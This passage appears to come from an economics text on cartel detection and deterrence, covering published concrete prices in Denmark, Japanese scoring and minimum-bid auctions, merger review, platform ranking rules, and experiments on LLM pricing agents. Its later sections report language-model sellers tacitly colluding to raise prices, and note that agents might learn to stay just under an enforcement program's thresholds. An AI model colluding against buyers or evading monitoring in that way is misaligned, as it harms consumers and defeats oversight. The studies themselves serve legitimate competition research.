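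The effect is clearest around Aarhus, the second-largest city. The authority released its first figures in April 1994, and by July prices at the four main plants serving the city had risen by 20% to 25%. Plants' prices had previously differed from the average by up to 30%. That difference shrank to 2% to 4%, and the largest discounts disappeared. The two biggest firms had plants about 2 km apart, and each could now check whether the other had undercut it. A trade association could hardly have provided such reliable information, because members that gave secret discounts would have had reason to misreport them.

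Construction was recovering at the time, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994. But the industry had produced over 50% more in 1987 while using only about 41% of its capacity, so a shortage is unlikely to explain the price rise. Wages were flat and cement became cheaper. Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994 and none from regions where the authority published nothing, which weakens the comparison. The best substitute is the working paper's data on several grades whose prices the authority did not publish. Those prices rose only in line with prices in general. The authority stopped publishing concrete prices in 1996.

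Publishing prices can help buyers make better choices, but it can also make it easier for sellers to collude, as Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007) describe in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*. After Israel required food retailers to post their stores' prices online in 2015, Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi found that prices fell by 4% to 5%. After Chile imposed the same requirement on petrol stations, Fernando Luco found that margins rose by nearly 10% on average, though by less where drivers searched more.

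The difference probably depends on who learns something new. Supermarkets could already send staff to read the prices on rivals' shelves, so the Israeli rule mainly informed shoppers. The prices Danish builders received were about three months old, so they were of little use for finding a bargain but still let sellers check on their rivals.

Openness in public tenders helps citizens check on officials, but it also helps members of a bidding ring see whether anyone has broken their agreement. The Kumatori builders could punish a firm that was supposed to lose but bid too low, because the town published every bid. The OECD advises buyers to avoid opening bids in public, to hide the number and names of bidders during the tender, and not to bring all the bidders together for a site visit. A buyer can hide bids from rivals and still send the losing bids to the competition authority, which needs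 them to screen for collusion, and to auditors, who can look for favouritism.

### Scores that a ring cannot predict

Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation awards about 15,000 construction contracts a year. Until 2005 the lowest bid nearly always won. The ministry then began to score each proposal on quality, such as how well it limits disruption to traffic, and to award the contract to the bidder with the most points per yen.

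Suppose a ring has chosen builder A to win a contract. A bids 100 million yen and gets 110 points, while builder B submits a cover bid of 104 million and gets 116 points. B wins, with 1.115 points per million yen to A's 1.100. The other members can see the bids and points but not the proposals, so they cannot tell whether B wrote an unusually good proposal to steal the contract or the evaluators were generous. Like the firms in Green and Porter's model, they must either punish a member that may be innocent or leave a possible cheat unpunished.

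Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2025) compared price-only and scoring auctions in *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions*. On contracts worth more than 200 million yen, winning bids averaged 96% of the *reserve price*, the most the ministry would pay, in price-only auctions and 88% in scoring auctions. Competing firms should have bid higher under scoring, because better proposals cost more to carry out.

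Bids also fell in the price-only auctions the ministry still held after the change. This fits a ring whose members expected less from future collusion and so had less to lose by cheating. Ortner and colleagues also studied contracts that came up every year. Under scoring, firms that narrowly had the lowest bid were still much more likely to be incumbents than firms that narrowly missed it, but the same was not true of firms that narrowly had the best score. The ring apparently kept assigning contracts to incumbents, but other firms sometimes won them on points.

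Japan also introduced leniency and raised cartel fines in January 2006, which could have lowered bids everywhere. Those changes do not easily explain why bids would have fallen more in scored auctions than in price-only auctions held at the same time. But the ministry chose which contracts to score and began with the large ones, so the two groups are not perfectly comparable.

Subjective points also give a corrupt official a way to choose the winner. *Rigging the Scores* (Chen, 2025) studies Chinese procurement auctions in which officials worked with firms to shape the scoring rules in their favour. It describes how some firms submitted uncompetitive bids just to reach the required number of bidders. Japan's ministry reduced this risk by having a committee of engineers award the points and keeping their names secret during their terms. Scoring by a fixed public formula would also reduce it,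 but would make the result easier for a ring to predict. A buyer therefore has to judge whether collusion or corruption is the bigger danger.

### Minimum bids that limit price wars

A buyer can also weaken a ring by making its punishments milder. Suppose two builders each have costs of 80 and a city will pay up to 120. If they collude at 120 and each wins half the contracts, each earns an average of 20 per contract. A builder that undercuts earns 40 once, and the price war that follows drives profit to zero, so the builders can collude if their discount factor is at least 0.50.

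Now suppose the city rejects any bid below 90. In a price war, both builders bid 90 and each earns 5 on average, which raises the minimum discount factor needed to sustain 120 to 0.57. Builders with a discount factor of 0.55 can no longer sustain 120 or any other price above 90. The winning bid falls from 120 to 90, even though the rule only prohibits bids below 90.

Chassang and Ortner (2019), in *Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids*, tested whether minimum bids weaken collusion by limiting price wars. They studied tenders held by cities in Japan's Ibaraki prefecture from 2007 to 2016, comparing several cities that introduced minimum bids with others that did not. Winning bids above the minimum fell. If firms were competing, a minimum should leave those bids unchanged or raise them, so the fall is evidence both that firms were colluding and that the threat of price wars had kept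 them from undercutting one another. The effect was larger for firms that bid often, which were more likely to be members of the bidding ring. According to Chassang and Kawai, more outsiders also entered, which is consistent with the ring having used price wars to keep them away.

The minimum must not be too high. If the two builders in the example had been competing at 80, a minimum of 90 would have cost the city 10 on every contract. Chassang and Ortner recommend setting it at the bottom of the range of past winning bids, where it has no effect on competing firms. Winning bids in the ministry's auctions rose after it introduced a minimum of about 75% of the reserve price in December 2006. By then some firms were apparently bidding low enough for the minimum to constrain them.

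### Contracts, entrants and mergers

Three suppliers can easily share three equal contracts, but one large contract is harder to share, especially if nobody knows when the next one will come. The OECD advises buyers to vary the size and timing of tenders, and to avoid splitting a purchase into as many lots as there are likely bidders. But large contracts can exclude small firms, and losing a bidder may cost the buyer more than collusion would have. As a compromise, buyers can let firms bid on individual lots or on any combination of them.

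A lower reserve price limits what a ring can charge. Suppose four builders' costs are each independently and equally likely to be anything from $1 million to $2 million, and their ring always bids the reserve price. Lowering that price from $2 million to $1.6 million saves the buyer 20%, with a 2.6% risk (0.4⁴) that none of the four can do the work at that price. The OECD also recommends keeping the reserve price secret, but secrecy does not guarantee lower bids. The Japanese ministry kept its reserve prices secret, and winning bids on large contracts still came to 96% of them.

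New bidders put more lasting pressure on a ring, because its members must either share the gain with them or compete against them. Buyers can attract new bidders by dropping unnecessary turnover or experience requirements and by accepting firms from other regions and countries. They can also check firms' qualifications during the tender instead of beforehand, so that bidders know less about who their competitors are.

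Competition authorities can block mergers that would leave a market with fewer sellers. When the number of sellers of identical goods falls from three to two, the minimum discount factor they need to collude drops from 0.67 to 0.50, so collusion becomes easier to sustain. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments with language-model agents as sellers, two agents took about 195 rounds to settle on a high price, four took about 542, and five had not done so after 1,000 rounds.

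Lawyers call this danger the *coordinated effects* of a merger, and authorities rarely act on it. In Antitrust Chronicle's *Coordinated Effects* (2023), Kirsten Edwards-Warren reviews ten years of British and EU merger cases. Authorities seldom discussed coordinated effects in their decisions, and when they did investigate, they found a problem less often than with other concerns. Only one British case (Breedon/Cemex) and one EU case (Spirit/Asco) led to a remedy designed solely to address coordinated effects. The folk theorem suggests one reason. Even if an authority shows that a merger would make collusion possible, the market may remain competitive, as many such markets do.

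### Platforms that reward the cheaper seller

An online platform decides which sellers a buyer sees first. Suppose that in the two-seller market it shows only the cheaper product, and picks one at random when prices are equal. A tiny price cut now doubles a colluding seller's profit, whereas before, the best deviation raised it by 22%. But a price war also hurts sellers more, because it drives prices down to cost. The minimum discount factor for collusion rises only from 0.39 to 0.50, so patient sellers can still collude.

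Those sellers would charge 1.80, the monopoly price when buyers see only one product. That is less than 1.925, but buyers would be worse off because they would have only one product to choose from. Their average benefit, net of the price, would fall from 0.33 to 0.29.

Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules of this kind in theory and in simulations with Q-learning sellers. According to Keppo and colleagues' summary, they showed that platforms can destabilise collusion by steering demand towards cheaper sellers. Based on the simulations, however, a platform may need to consider past prices and treat sellers unequally to do this.

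For example, a platform could show only the seller that cuts its price, and keep showing it until its rival is more than 0.30 cheaper. That seller could then charge 1.30, and its rival could replace it only by selling below cost. The visible seller would earn 0.283 a period, compared with 0.276 from colluding at 1.80, so undercutting would be more profitable however patient the sellers were. The rule also raises a Q-learner's estimate of the value of the state that follows a price cut. At 1.30, buyers would be about as well off as with both products available at the competitive price of 1.473. But the hidden seller might leave the platform, and the remaining seller would then have no competitor to keep its price down.

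Some economists and regulators have considered limiting how often sellers can change their prices. One argument for this comes from Brown and MacKay's model, in which a seller whose software updates its price hourly charges 1.55 and a rival that updates weekly charges 1.64. If the two had to set their prices at the same time, both prices would fall back to 1.473.

A speed limit would do much less against collusion that depends on punishment. At an interest rate of 5% a year, and with no other reason to discount the future, the two sellers could sustain the monopoly price unless they had to wait about 19 years between price changes. Petrol retailers in Perth could change their prices only once a day, and they reached a stable arrangement sooner than those in Melbourne. A limit also delays price cuts when costs fall. Austria's 2011 rule avoids that delay by letting petrol stations cut prices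 at any time but raise them only once a day. But rivals can still match a cut at once, and a fixed time for increases could become a focal point, as Thursday did in Perth.

### Warnings, damages and an extra seller

A regulator can test a measure on LLM agents before imposing it on a real market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three measures on DeepSeek-V3.1 in the two-seller market, using the two prompts from Fish and colleagues' experiment. The table shows the results for the prompt that tells agents not to undermine profitability, with seven runs per condition. The third column places the price, not the profit, on a scale from competitive (0) to monopoly (1).

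| Measure | Average price | Position on the scale | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Extra seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

In each period, the simulation subtracted damages from each seller's profit. The damages equaled the seller's accumulated overcharges multiplied by a chance of detection that rose with the average price. Nobody told the agents about this formula, and their written plans contained no clear sign that they had noticed it. The deduction averaged less than 5% of profit in the last 50 of each run's 300 periods, when prices were close to the competitive level.

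The extra seller set its prices at random around 1.47. Its presence lowered the competitive price for the other two to about 1.38, which accounts for less than a quarter of the fall in their prices. They charged even less than that, which reduced their profits. Garra points out that such low prices are not necessarily a sensible goal, and that a regulator copying the measure would have to put a real competitor into the market. The experiment did not force any price cuts, so it shows that prices fell but not whether the agents had stopped punishing each other.

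Agents given the other prompt, which reminds them that lower prices sell more, charged an average of 1.40 before any measure was applied. A measure tested only on these agents would have had nothing to correct.

### Written bans and enforced rules

A firm could also tell its agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared such a ban with published rules that a program enforced. Two firms run by language models chose how much of each of two products to make. The main sign of collusion was each firm taking over one product. The researchers rated each run from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the firms specialised than competing firms would and how concentrated each product's market became.

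| Rules | Average rating | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44% |
| Published rules with sanctions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

Each row covers 90 runs across six pairings of three models, including each model paired with itself. Under the enforced rules, a program monitored the firms' output and first issued a warning, then fined a firm 35% of its profit for the round, rising to 75% and 100% for repeated violations. As a last resort, it suspended the firm from the market. Firms could earn credits towards smaller fines by returning to competitive behaviour. Across the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The rules reduced the average rating for all six pairings.

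The ratings may overstate the benefit, because the program punished firms for the same specialisation and concentration that the ratings measured. Agents could have learned to avoid those patterns while still restricting output. Total profit fell by 16%, but partly because of the fines, so the fall does not show how much buyers gained. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just under fixed thresholds, and they did not test markets with more than two firms or with direct communication.

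Their written ban made GPT-5 Mini collude more, raising its average rating from 2.93 to 3.60. Yet Keppo and colleagues found the opposite when they told the same model to avoid collusion in a pricing game. Prices fell from 2.31, which is 57% above the competitive level, to 1.04, which is 29% below it. In the standard two-seller market, a seller charging 1.04 earns about a tenth of the competitive profit, so few firms would keep such an instruction. A regulator would also struggle to check that a firm was using it. The experiments used different wording, markets and measures of collusion, any of which could explain the conflicting results.

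When one of two sellers could not see its rival's past prices, the price lift fell by 15 percentage points with both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini. The remaining lift was 7% with DeepSeek-R1 but 42% with GPT-5-mini.
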